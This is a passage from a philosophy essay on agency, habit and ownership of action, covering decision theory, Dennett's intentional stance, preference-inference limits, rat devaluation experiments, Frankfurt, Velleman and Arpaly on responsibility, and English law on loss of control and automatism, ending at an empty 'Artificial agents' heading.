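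Barandiaran and colleagues' formal definition also requires that the change the system makes help to maintain it. Read strictly, this implies that a bacterium chasing a useless chemical isn't acting, though it seems more natural to say that it is acting and failing. Adding "usually" would probably fix that. A hunger striker is a bigger problem, since she is certainly an agent and is doing the opposite of maintaining herself. They anticipate this objection, replying that biological survival isn't the only source of norms and that a person may also maintain her habits or the coherence of her behaviour. But a tic that grows stronger each time it occurs also maintains itself, and we don't want to call it an action for that reason.

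### How low should the line go?

A definition that covers both bacteria and hunger strikers may not explain much about either. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, raises this worry about even a fairly broad category of intentional agents. Suppose a bee flies towards nectar whenever it senses some nearby, and keeps trying even when an impassable barrier is in the way. Information about the nectar both guides the flight and directly triggers it. If the bee also had a desire that lost its force when the nectar was out of reach, it could give up and do something else. O'Brien imagines a cat that stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog and retreats to lie in the sun. On this view, intentional agents need desires because they need that sort of flexibility. But they don't always need a purpose in mind, since someone can whistle purposefully while she works without having one.

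Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, proposes a different requirement: an agent must be able to model the outcomes of the various actions it could take. Someone choosing between trains would meet this requirement. It would seem to exclude a bacterium that only compares the current sugar level with the level a moment ago, and perhaps O'Brien's cat as well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three claims that critics of the standard account might make: that some non-human agents have no mental representations, that we should explain much human action without them, and that we should explain all action without them. The bacterium supports only the first. Slips of habit and idle tongue movements give some support to the second, although the woman who turned left at least knew that she was driving. None of these cases makes the third likely, because it would require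 us to explain, without mentioning a plan, how someone who set an alarm the night before caught the 9.15 train.

The table applies four of the criteria to six cases. Some of the verdicts are inferences, because the philosophers concerned don't discuss every case.

| Case | Standard account: suitable attitudes cause it | Frankfurt: the agent guides it | Hyman: cognitive and motor systems produce it together | Minimal agency: a self-maintaining system regulates its exchanges |
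|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee jerk | No | No, a mechanism in the body controls it | No | Left open for useful reflexes |
| Idle tongue movement | Only if there was a faint desire | Probably, since the person can stop it | Probably, though executive control may be missing | Doubtful, as it seems to serve no norm |
| Getting off the bus from habit | Yes, if a standing intention causes it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if keeping up a way of life counts |
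| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | No | Unclear, since it is hard to separate the agent from the mechanism | Not covered, as the criterion is for human beings | Yes, if its metabolism affects its swimming |
| Thermostat | No | No, it corrects the temperature but nobody in it does the guiding | Not covered, though it causes changes | No, people set its target and it doesn't maintain itself |
| Catching a train as planned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if plans can supply norms |

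## Reading desires off behaviour: utility, prediction and habit

An onlooker can't see whether the passenger who gets off at her usual stop wants to go to work or is only acting out of habit, so he has to infer it from her behaviour. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, has an exact method for this. It calculates numbers that look like the strengths of a person's desires from her choices between options. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether we can learn anything from these numbers about what moved her.

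### From choices to numbers

Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Her ranking doesn't show whether she likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a way to find out. We offer her either a certain trip to Bangkok or a lottery ticket that wins a trip to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If this happens when the ticket has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

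These numbers are utilities, and the sum is the ticket's *expected utility*: the utility of each prize times its probability, added up. The method assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, which isn't obvious. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived this assumption from four axioms about her preferences:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
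- *Transitivity*: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity*: if B comes between A and C in her ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that she likes exactly as much as B.
- *Independence*: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

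They proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, that gives a higher expected utility to whichever lottery she prefers. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4. Because the zero point and unit are arbitrary, utilities can't be compared between people. Two travellers can have the same utility function even if one longs to visit Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

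People don't always satisfy the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais invented an example with a hundred numbered tickets. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many take the certain money. They then face the same choice, except that tickets 35 to 100 now pay nothing on either option, and many switch to the gamble. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies that it is smaller, so no utility function fits both. Yet it doesn't seem foolish to dread ending up with nothing when one could have had $2,400 for certain.

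When a utility function exists, it describes a person's choices but not what produced them. The proof doesn't require her to calculate expected utilities, or even to think about the outcomes. A machine that looked up each choice in a list would also have a utility function, as long as the listed choices satisfied the axioms.

### Is a preference a state of mind?

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe two ways of understanding the preferences in such a theory. Behaviourists think preferences only redescribe what people choose, while mentalists think they are real mental states that explain those choices. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended an extreme form of behaviourism in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". In their view, two theories that predict the same choices do not really differ.

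Dietrich and List, who are mentalists, reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. Dietrich and List also argue that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, such as electrons, and that the best theories of economic choice require something that plays the role of preferences. This second argument is less convincing than the first. A behaviourist can say that the theory requires only a ranking that fits the choices, and that a ranking can summarise choices without causing them.

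Dietrich and List's best case is a dinner guest invented by Amartya Sen. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. If the large apple has already gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices. The guest is probably being polite, but someone seeking approval or obeying a rule of etiquette could make the same choices. Dietrich and List think one of these explanations is correct, and that researchers could look for it by asking the guest or by watching what the guest does in new situations.

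We also have to decide what the guest is choosing between before we can attribute any preferences. The guest's choices become consistent if we count taking the biggest apple on the plate as a different option from taking the same apple when there is a bigger one. But with enough distinctions like this, any choices would be consistent. So even describing the options relies on a guess about what the guest cares about.

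Thoma (2021) argues in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that the need for such distinctions counts against the mentalists. We ordinarily explain why someone drank a cup of coffee by saying that she wanted coffee. The preferences in decision theory have to be far more specific, such as a preference for drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have a separate mental state for every such case. She prefers to treat preferences as summaries of choices and use them as clues to broader desires. People also choose from habit, on impulse or out of a sense of obligation, and researchers have applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. A behaviourist can use the same mathematics for all these choices without knowing what causes them.

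Okasha (2015) argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that mentalism is better for describing how people choose, but that behaviourism is essential for saying how they ought to choose. The standard account of action is descriptive, and it holds that desires *cause* what people do. A summary of someone's choices can't cause those choices. So if Thoma is right, a utility function isn't a desire in Davidson's sense, although it may be good evidence of one.

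### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to avoid choosing between these views by starting from prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we rely on what things are made of and how such things behave, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we assume that a thing will do what its makers designed it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want, beginning with basics such as food, comfort and survival. Then we predict that it will do whatever furthers those desires.

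People predict each other this way so habitually that they hardly notice, and it nearly always works. Dennett points out that it also works on thermostats and on clams, which keep their shells shut until they are "convinced" that danger has passed. An electrician once explained to him how to protect a water pump by describing what lightning "wants". Dennett concluded that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively with the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

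Realists about desire object that predictive success isn't enough. They think that whether someone has a desire depends on what is going on inside her, much as whether she has a virus does. In Frankfurt's example, a boy moves a spider's legs with strings. If he always walks it towards the nearest crumb, we can predict its path by supposing that it wants crumbs, but the plan is the boy's. Dennett could reply that our predictions will fail once the boy stops pulling the strings, but this reply doesn't work if he never stops.

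Dennett thought that desires are more than an observer's interpretation. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes him as writing that human affairs contain patterns that "impose themselves, not quite inexorably but with great vigor", whatever the physical details. Someone who could trace every physical event but had no concept of beliefs and desires would find it miraculous that ordinary people's predictions came true.

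Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees with much of this but wants a stricter test. He imagines a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. We could say that it wants food, but the rule about the chemical already covers everything it does. Another animal might get food in many different ways, in response to many different signs, and its movements would have nothing in common except that each was likely to bring it food. Bennett thinks that only the second animal's behaviour justifies saying that it wants food, because we would miss the pattern in its movements if we didn't mention food. He calls this test the unity condition. A thermostat fails it because one rule about closing a switch below a certain temperature describes all its behaviour. It has no other response, such as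 closing a window that someone has left open.

Kim Sterelny's drives are harder to rule out. Suppose a hungry rat runs about, sniffs in corners and eats what it finds. It may have a desire that represents food as a goal, or a drive that makes it restless when short of food and makes it eat when it finds some. In ordinary conditions the drive explains the rat's behaviour as well as the desire would, and requires us to assume less about its mind. Either way the rat is acting from a desire in the broad sense, but that desire represents a goal only in the first case.

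### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that we couldn't settle such questions by watching someone, however long we watched. They asked whether a computer could learn what people want by observing them. They represented a person as a *reward function*, R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, p, which turns the reward function into a *policy*. The policy specifies what the person will do in every situation. An onlooker who knew the whole policy would still have to work out which planner and reward function produced it.

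For example, a woman chooses each morning between coffee, tea and water. She takes coffee if there is any, tea if there is no coffee, and water if there is nothing else. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Coffee | Tea | Water | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner with reward R | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Takes the drink with the highest value |
| Anti-rational planner with reward −R | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lowest value |
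| Fixed disposition with no reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | Takes coffee, or else tea, or else water |

On the second explanation, she loathes coffee and always picks what she likes least. Taking the coffee away doesn't help us decide between the explanations, because all three predict that she will then choose tea. She chooses it on the first because 0.5 is more than 0, on the second because −0.5 is less than 0, and on the third because tea is next on the list.

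This works for any planner and any reward function. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner −p that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Given the reward function −R, −p therefore produces the same policy as p does given R. They also show that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward. Von Neumann and Morgenstern arrive at a definite utility function only because they assume that people choose the option with the *higher* expected utility, which amounts to assuming a rational planner.

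Preferring the simplest explanation does little to decide between R, −R and the fixed disposition. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward function. Reversing the signs of both takes very little extra code, so R and −R are about equally simple. Any program that specifies a planner and a reward function also determines the policy, and turning that policy into a fixed disposition takes only a little more code. The fixed disposition is therefore never much more complicated than the simplest explanation.

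Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic explanation of the woman's choices would probably be longer than any of these, because it would have to include all the ways she chooses badly. Their results about simplicity depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that made any favoured explanation short.

Nobody would take the second explanation of the coffee seriously, but a host who did, and who wanted to please the woman, would bring her water, the drink she likes least on the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they pursue it, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. Dennett's rule that we should attribute the desires something *ought* to have is an assumption of this kind. Asking the woman what she likes doesn't avoid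 the problem, because her answer is more behaviour and she might state the opposite of her real tastes. There may still be a fact about what she wants, and a realist can take the problem to show that a desire is more than a pattern in behaviour.

### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists are mostly interested in a simple kind of fixed disposition, a habit that links one cue to one response, so in practice they don't have to rule out every possible fixed disposition. Stephen Butterfill's lecture page *dual process theory contra decision theory* compares this habitual process with a goal-directed one. In the habitual process, when an animal is rewarded for an action it performs in the presence of a cue, the reward strengthens the link between the cue and the action. Whether the animal acts next time depends only on how strong the link is. In the goal-directed process, it depends on whether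 the animal believes that the action leads to the outcome and desires the outcome. The habit contains no information about the reward that built it, so the two processes should lead to different behaviour if the reward becomes worthless.

Adams and Dickinson used this difference to design the outcome devaluation test. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes how hungry rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters then devalue the pellets, either by letting the rats eat as many as they want or by making them feel sick after eating some. Finally, the rats get the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces anything. If pellets still arrived, a rat could learn to stop because pressing now led to something unpleasant. A rat that presses less from the start must be combining two things it learned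 separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are no longer worth having.

After moderate training, rats pressed less once the food was spoiled, but after much longer training they kept pressing. Adams discovered this effect of long training, and *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that a long series of studies replicated it. The same movement can therefore be goal-directed in one rat and habitual in another.

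The version with sickness also helps to separate drives from desires. A rat full of pellets might press less because its hunger drive has gone. But if the rat is still hungry and has only learned that these pellets make it ill, a general hunger drive should make it press the lever as much as before. A separate drive for each food could explain why it presses less, but a drive that fades when the food loses its value, and that moves the rat only to do what it has learned will produce that food, would be a desire for a goal.

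Behaviour can change with the value of an outcome without being goal-directed. Robinson and Berridge's salt-starved rats became more interested in the lever when salt became valuable, although nibbling the lever had never produced salt. A goal-directed animal must also act because its action brings the outcome. Experimenters can test this by delivering the pellets whether or not the rat presses. If the rat is pressing to get pellets, it should soon stop.

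Devaluation doesn't strictly overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result. One could still claim that the rat loves feeling sick and always avoids what it loves, or that it has a fixed disposition to press less after pellets have made it ill. The experiment rules out a simple link between cue and response, but only if we assume that sickness makes food less attractive to rats, which is hard to doubt. A fixed disposition could still fit, but it would need a new clause for every way food can gain or lose value. Those clauses would have nothing in common except the value of food, so by the unity condition we could say that the rat wants food.

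### Trying to give people habits

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported a similar effect in people. They trained 31 people, some for one day and some for three, to press keys for two snacks. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough. Those who had trained for three days were more inclined to keep pressing for the snack they no longer wanted.

de Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits through longer training, and failed every time. Two of the attempts used Tricomi's own task. In another experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to avoid unpleasant electric shocks. A white rectangle on the left of a screen meant that a shock to the left wrist was coming unless the student pressed the left pedal within three quarters of a second, and the right side worked in the same way. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the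 other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. A student with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist, but extra practice didn't make students any more likely to do so.

This doesn't show that people lack habits. Thirty-three trials is very little practice compared with years of making coffee every morning, and students who have just learned that one wrist is safe have good reason to think about what they are doing. But it does affect how we should interpret failures on the test. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, tend to keep responding after devaluation. De Wit and colleagues think their own results fit better with weak goal-directed control in these patients than with unusually strong habits. On that view, a patient keeps pressing because she fails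 to use what she knows about the outcome, and the cue may affect her no more strongly than it affects anyone else.

People can also seem to fail a devaluation test because the devaluation didn't work. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that this leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Someone who has eaten a large bowl of crisps may still want a few more, and so keep pressing the key. De Wit and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by asking the students afterwards how confident they had been that the signal for the disconnected wrist no longer meant a shock.

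So the test gives better evidence of desires than of habits. If someone stops working for an outcome once it is worthless to her, and nothing else has changed, the best explanation is that she had been working for it because she desired it. If she carries on, she may be acting from habit, but she may also still want it a little or not have realised that it is now worthless. Suppose the bus passenger gets a message on the way that her office has closed for the day. If she stays on the bus and goes into town, she had been travelling in order to get to work. If she gets off at her usual stop, we should check whether she read the message before we attribute this to habit.

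## When an action belongs to the person: ownership and responsibility

Even if the bus passenger got off out of habit, she did get off, and the man who lost the argument did kick the door. Yet people often disown what they do from habit or passion. They say "I wasn't myself" or "I did it without thinking", and hope that others will judge them less harshly.

These excuses conflate three questions: whether a person acted, whether the action was her own, and whether she deserves blame. Roughly, an action is a person's own if it expresses her, and not just an impulse she happened to have. Philosophers disagree about how to make that more precise.

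### Frankfurt's three addicts

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He thought people differ from other animals because they care which of their desires move them. A desire to take a drug is a first-order desire, and a desire to have that desire is a second-order one. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand it, though he has no wish to take the drug. A man who wants to concentrate on his work may also want that desire to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called this further desire a *second-order volition*.

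He then compared three addicts with the same irresistible craving:

- The *unwilling addict* hates his addiction and always struggles against it, but always loses. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win.
- The *wanton addict* may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which of them wins. He can still be clever about getting hold of the drug. Frankfurt counted very young children and all animals with desires as wantons.
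- The *willing addict* is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would try to renew it.

The unwilling addict *identifies* with his desire to refrain by taking its side. He can therefore say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own, even though the craving is literally one of his desires. The willing addict identifies with the craving. His will isn't free, since the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to, but Frankfurt thought he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for doing so.

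Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that both addicts lack control over what they do, but only the willing one expresses himself in doing it. If responsibility depended on control, neither would be responsible. Frankfurt held the willing addict responsible and excused the unwilling one, so he must have thought that self-expression matters more than control.

On the standard account, all three addicts act, because a desire for the drug and a belief about how to get it cause what they do. Whether the action is their own depends on a further condition, identification, which doesn't require much self-awareness. Frankfurt allowed that people can be unaware of their desires or mistaken about them, and that agreement between what moves a person and what she wants to be moved by can be "thoughtless and spontaneous". Some people, for example, are kind without effort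 and are glad to be. So on his view, an action done from passion or skill can be fully a person's own.

A second-order volition, however, is only another desire. The unwilling addict might one day decide that his wish to be clean was just left over from a strict upbringing, and disown that too. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no question about a third or fourth order arises. But people can be very decisive about attitudes they absorbed without thinking. Gary Watson, who made this objection famous in 1975, looked instead to what a person values. He distinguished wanting something from thinking it good, and held that a person acts unfreely when her own motives prevent her from getting what she most values. This better explains why one side of the addict's conflict should count as his, but it works only if people's judgements about what is good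 represent them better than their feelings do.

### Velleman's missing agent

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), J. David Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him into increasingly sharp replies, and they part in anger. Later he realises that weeks of growing grievances had led him to resolve to end the friendship, and that this had sharpened his replies. His desires caused a decision, which caused what he said, and the causal chain was not a freak one like that of Davidson's climber. Still, he may feel that his resentment was speaking, rather than he himself.

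Velleman's argument from such cases goes roughly like this:

1. A person can dissociate herself from any ordinary desire or belief, as the unwilling addict does from his craving.
2. So these states could cause behaviour that makes sense in their light while she takes no part in it.
3. In human action of the fullest kind, she does take part.
4. So there must be more to such action than causation by desires and beliefs.

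*Velleman's self-referential theory of action* (Speaks, 2004) explains that Velleman didn't accept the person herself as a special kind of cause, over and above the events in her mind. He looked instead for a motive that could play the agent's part and that nobody could disown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he settled on the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which strengthens whichever other motive has the best reasons behind it. Someone who asks whether she has any reason to go along with this desire is already acting from it.

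This is ingenious, but a motive isn't the person just because nobody can escape it. It also doesn't clearly give the right result about the quarrel, because Velleman may have thought, as he spoke, that his friend deserved every word.

Michael Bratman agrees that the standard account leaves out self-government but doesn't think the missing piece has to be a motive nobody can disown. He appeals to *self-governing policies*, commitments about which desires to count as reasons when deciding what to do. A man might have a policy of never treating a wish to get even as a reason. Bratman thinks such policies express where the man stands because they help organize his life over time. This fits Bratman's general theory of intentions as plans, and it explains why the man would feel that a spiteful remark was unlike him. The account applies less clearly to a person who has never formed a policy about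 spite.

Alfred Mele replied that Velleman was looking for the wrong thing, because the agent is just the human being who acts. Agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither, so no desire could be the agent. Someone who acts on a motive she rejects still takes part in the action, though in a defective way. This seems right about the quarrel, since Velleman himself must have chosen the words that would hurt that particular friend. But Mele's reply settles only that Velleman acted, not what is defective about acting on a motive one rejects.

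In *Agency and Actions*, Hornsby (2004) thinks that the standard account leaves out the agent from the start by describing actions as bodily movements caused by states inside a person. Adding another state won't fix this. Suppose a woman who wants revenge on a producer spoils his show, either by putting a sleeping tablet in the star's drink or by not turning up. If she doesn't turn up, there is no movement to explain, yet we explain what she did in the same way and would presumably blame her for it too. In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby suggests that someone raises her arm intentionally when it rises because she tries to raise it, and she thereby exercises her capacity to raise it. Hornsby admits that this is circular, but it keeps the person in the account and would leave open exactly what her desires contribute.

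Christine Korsgaard requires much more for behaviour to be fully an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* explains that, for her, it must come from the person as a whole. The person needs something like a political constitution, which sets out how decisions are made, and must identify with the principle on which she acts. Otherwise only a part of her has acted, and Korsgaard wants a connection between people and their actions that makes it fair to hold them responsible. The same article raises the worry that a state that insisted on making everything within its borders its own act would be totalitarian. Most states leave a good deal to markets, within a framework of laws. A person might likewise leave a good deal to feeling and skill without governing herself badly.

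### Huckleberry Finn

Nomy Arpaly thinks these philosophers rely too much on what people endorse. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) she discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, a white boy travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes helping Jim amounts to stealing from the woman who owns him. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but when two armed men ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, Huck says white, then scolds himself for being weak.

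Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit for helping Jim, even though Huck scolds himself for it. He would be right to scold himself if a person's judgement determined where he stands. On Frankfurt's account, he looks rather like the unwilling addict, because he wants his sense of duty to win and his fondness for Jim defeats it. But Arpaly argues that Huck's feelings reflect better on him than his principles do. He has spent weeks hearing about Jim's hopes and fears, and has come to see him as a person much like himself, though he never puts it that way. Jim's humanity moves him to help, and it is also what makes helping right. A boy who kept quiet only because armed men made him nervous would deserve much less credit.

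Huck wants to protect Jim, so his case is not one of action without desire. He knows that he is protecting Jim, but he doesn't recognise that he has a good reason to do it.

If people can earn praise for motives they don't endorse, they can presumably earn blame for them too. In 1999 Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder proposed that a person deserves more praise or blame for an action the better its motives fit with the rest of her character. On this view, she deserves less of either for an action that really is out of character. The view is harder to apply to addicts, because a craving around which someone has organised her days for ten years is in one way very well integrated. Real people's motives are also harder to know than those of characters in a novel. People often explain their own behaviour wrongly, so a man who claims that his good heart overruled his principles may be mistaken or flattering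 himself.

Some feelings that override judgement differ from Huck's. In *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, Silverstein imagines that he has an extreme fear of fire and sprints for the exit when an alarm sounds. The alarm is a good reason to leave, but in his panic he doesn't respond to it as a reason, and Silverstein says we attribute the sprint to his fear and not simply to him. Huck doesn't think of Jim's humanity as a reason either. But Silverstein argues that people may be able to respond to a reason as a reason without judging that it is one, which could explain the difference between the cases. Someone with Silverstein's imagined phobia might well run even if he knew the alarm was only a drill. Huck lies because Jim is in danger, and would have had no cause to lie if the men had been looking for a lost dog.

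### Railton's regress

Peter Railton has a more general argument against making reflection the source of ownership. *Making Sense of Akrasia* reconstructs it. ("Akrasia" is the Greek word for acting against one's own better judgement.) In outline:

1. Suppose that an action is fully a person's own only if she does something special to make it so, such as choosing it or endorsing her reasons for it.
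2. There is a gap between deciding to do something and starting to do it, and another between starting and finishing. She has to fill these gaps by doing further things.
3. If the action is to be hers, what she does to fill the gaps must be hers too.
4. By step 1, each of these things then needs its own choice or endorsement, which brings gaps of its own.
5. So she could never finish making an action her own.

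This argument resembles Ryle's regress about intelligent action, and one could similarly reply that endorsing one's reasons might be a standing attitude, like knowing how the door opens in Ginet's example, rather than something one has to do each time. The argument does work against the view that each action needs an act of endorsement. Railton concludes that deliberation depends on non-deliberate processes that respond to reasons, and that these "make us the agents we are".

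The regress alone doesn't prove that the undeliberated responses behind deliberation are the person's own actions, since deliberation also depends on blood reaching the brain, which is nobody's action. If an undeliberated response is the person's action, that has to be because it responds to reasons, which it can do well or badly. McAninch (2015) notes that the view Railton attacks is attractive because we can't properly hold someone answerable for an action that isn't attributable to her. Anyone who gives up reflection as the test needs another way to explain that connection.

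*Making Sense of Akrasia* uses the regress to explain how people act against their own judgement. Someone who can act skilfully and on purpose without deliberating can also act against a conclusion she has just reached. In J. L. Austin's example, a college dinner has one portion of ice cream for each guest, and Austin is tempted to take two and does. He doesn't snatch the food or wolf it down, so it would be strange to say that he lost control of himself.

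Velleman later found something to admire in people who don't reflect. In "The Way of the Wanton" he argued that attending to a motive distances a person from what she is doing. Someone absorbed in peeling an orange may not notice that she is thirsty, while someone who dwells on her thirst is slower to get a drink. Second-order volitions can bring her back in touch with her motives, but complete absorption removes the distance altogether. His models come from the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese Daoist text. One is a woodworker who, before he begins to carve, forgets payment, praise and blame, and even that he has a body.

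*Is Zhuangzi a Wanton?* describes Velleman's skilled sage as a "higher" wanton. Unlike an animal, he had to monitor and correct himself to acquire his skill, and he can do so again if something goes wrong. *The Unskilled Zhuangzi* objects that the *Zhuangzi*'s Inner Chapters criticise this sort of skill at least as often as they celebrate it. This objection affects who deserves credit for the ideal more than whether anyone could live up to it. A bigger problem is that a pickpocket could be just as absorbed as the woodworker. If the woodworker's work is still his own when he stops monitoring himself, then being in flow doesn't excuse the pickpocket.

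### A punch

In "Freedom and Resentment", Strawson argued that blame is closely tied to attitudes such as resentment and indignation, which express a demand that people treat one another with some goodwill. These attitudes are stronger when the injury is worse, and when the agent's will is more "identified with, or indifferent to, it". So a person can deserve blame for not caring about a harm as well as for wanting it.

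Suppose the man who lost the argument punches his opponent instead of the door. He acts, since he picks a target and aims at it, whether or not he has the further purpose that Hursthouse thought such outbursts often lack. Theories differ on whether the punch is his own. If he hates his temper, Frankfurt would have to say that he hasn't identified with the anger that moved him, and Bratman that he has broken his own policy. Arpaly would want to know with whom he loses his temper. If he loses it with his wife and his juniors but never with his boss, his outbursts probably reveal what he thinks he can get away with, and his disapproval of them matters little.

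He deserves blame on either description, unless he couldn't stop himself. Frankfurt's unwilling addict seems blameless partly because his craving is irresistible. We are much less inclined to excuse a man who hates his craving but could resist it with some effort. So disowning a motive doesn't seem to be enough to excuse acting on it.

English criminal law is stricter still. Section 54 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 provides a defence of loss of control, but it applies only to murder and only reduces the crime to manslaughter. The killer must have lost self-control because he feared serious violence, or because extremely grave words or conduct gave him a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged. The defence also requires that someone of the same sex and age, with normal tolerance and self-restraint, might have reacted similarly. It doesn't cover a considered desire for revenge.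 Losing an argument would not give the man this defence. Even where the defence succeeds, the killing remains something he did and a serious crime. His anger lessens the offence only because he had some grounds for it and other people might have lost control too.

### A swerve

An experienced driver swerves to avoid a child who has run into the road, and hits a cyclist. She has no time to deliberate, but she does steer the car, unlike a driver whose car veers because a tyre bursts. By Davidson's test, hitting the cyclist is something she does, because she swerves on purpose, even though she doesn't hit the cyclist intentionally.

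*Two Forms of Deliberation* argues that Dreyfus's account of absorbed coping makes it hard to hold people responsible for what they do while absorbed. If the situation simply draws the right movement out of a person, and she isn't acting for a reason, it is unclear what she would be answering for. McDowell does better here, because on his view she can act for a reason without stepping back to consider it. Someone who swerves to avoid a child, for example, can explain that she swerved because the child was there. The swerve seems as much her own as anything she does after an hour's thought, and it may show more of what she cares about.

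A driver who reacts to an emergency probably deserves no blame if any competent driver would have done the same. But suppose she was speeding, or had long ago stopped checking for cyclists. Aristotle thought that people are partly responsible for their dispositions, since an unjust man could once have avoided becoming unjust. By the same reasoning, we can blame the driver for the habits she brought to the emergency, even though she had no time to correct them then.

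This works less well for habits that people pick up before they can judge them, or from a teacher they had every reason to trust. If her instructor taught her never to bother with the mirror, he deserves some blame too, but that needn't reduce hers. Frankfurt pointed out that if two people each flick a switch at the same moment, and either switch would turn on the light, each is fully responsible for turning it on, though neither is solely responsible.

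### Milk in the tea

A woman knows that her guest has a serious allergy to milk. While they are talking, she makes him tea and adds milk, as she does for everyone. She pours the right amount and stops before the cup overflows, so the pouring is not a reflex. Davidson would count adding the milk as her action because she was making tea on purpose, and Felletti would count it because she was in control of it.

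On most of the accounts described here, however, the action is hardly her own. It goes against her values and any policy she has about guests, and she doesn't identify with whatever moved her. Arpaly would find no ill will in it. Yet her guest could reasonably be angry, and it would be odd if she felt no need to apologise. Strawson's mention of indifference helps explain this. If she would have remembered her own child's allergy, the guest may suspect that she didn't care enough about his. One lapse is weak evidence of that, since people also forget things that matter enormously to them. She may still be to blame for carelessness if she could easily have put the milk away before she started.

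Lawyers use the word *automatism* for movements over which a person has no voluntary control, such as a convulsion. A driver who crashes during a convulsion has a defence, unless he was at fault for getting into that state. In the case behind *Attorney-General's Reference (No. 2 of 1992)*, a lorry driver steered onto the hard shoulder of an English motorway, drove along it for about 700 metres and hit a stationary vehicle, killing two people. An expert witness told the jury that long, featureless roads can produce "driving without awareness", a trance-like state in which people may keep steering. The jury acquitted him. The Court of Appeal later ruled that the jury should not have been allowed to consider this defence, because automatism requires a "total destruction of voluntary control", and a driver in this state still has some.

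The court drew the line in much the same place as Frankfurt, who defined action by guidance. A man who is still steering is driving, even if he has little idea that he is doing it. Whether he is guilty depends on the offence. Theft requires dishonesty, so a shopper who absent-mindedly walks out with a jar of coffee isn't a thief, although walking out was her action. Careless driving requires only that someone drive worse than a competent and careful driver would, so a wandering mind is no excuse and may be what made the driving careless.

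Neither crime requires that the act express who the person is. Courts have practical reasons not to ask whether it does, since nearly every defendant would disown the act. The question comes up after conviction, when judges in England may give a lighter sentence to someone who shows remorse or has a good record.

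## Artificial agents

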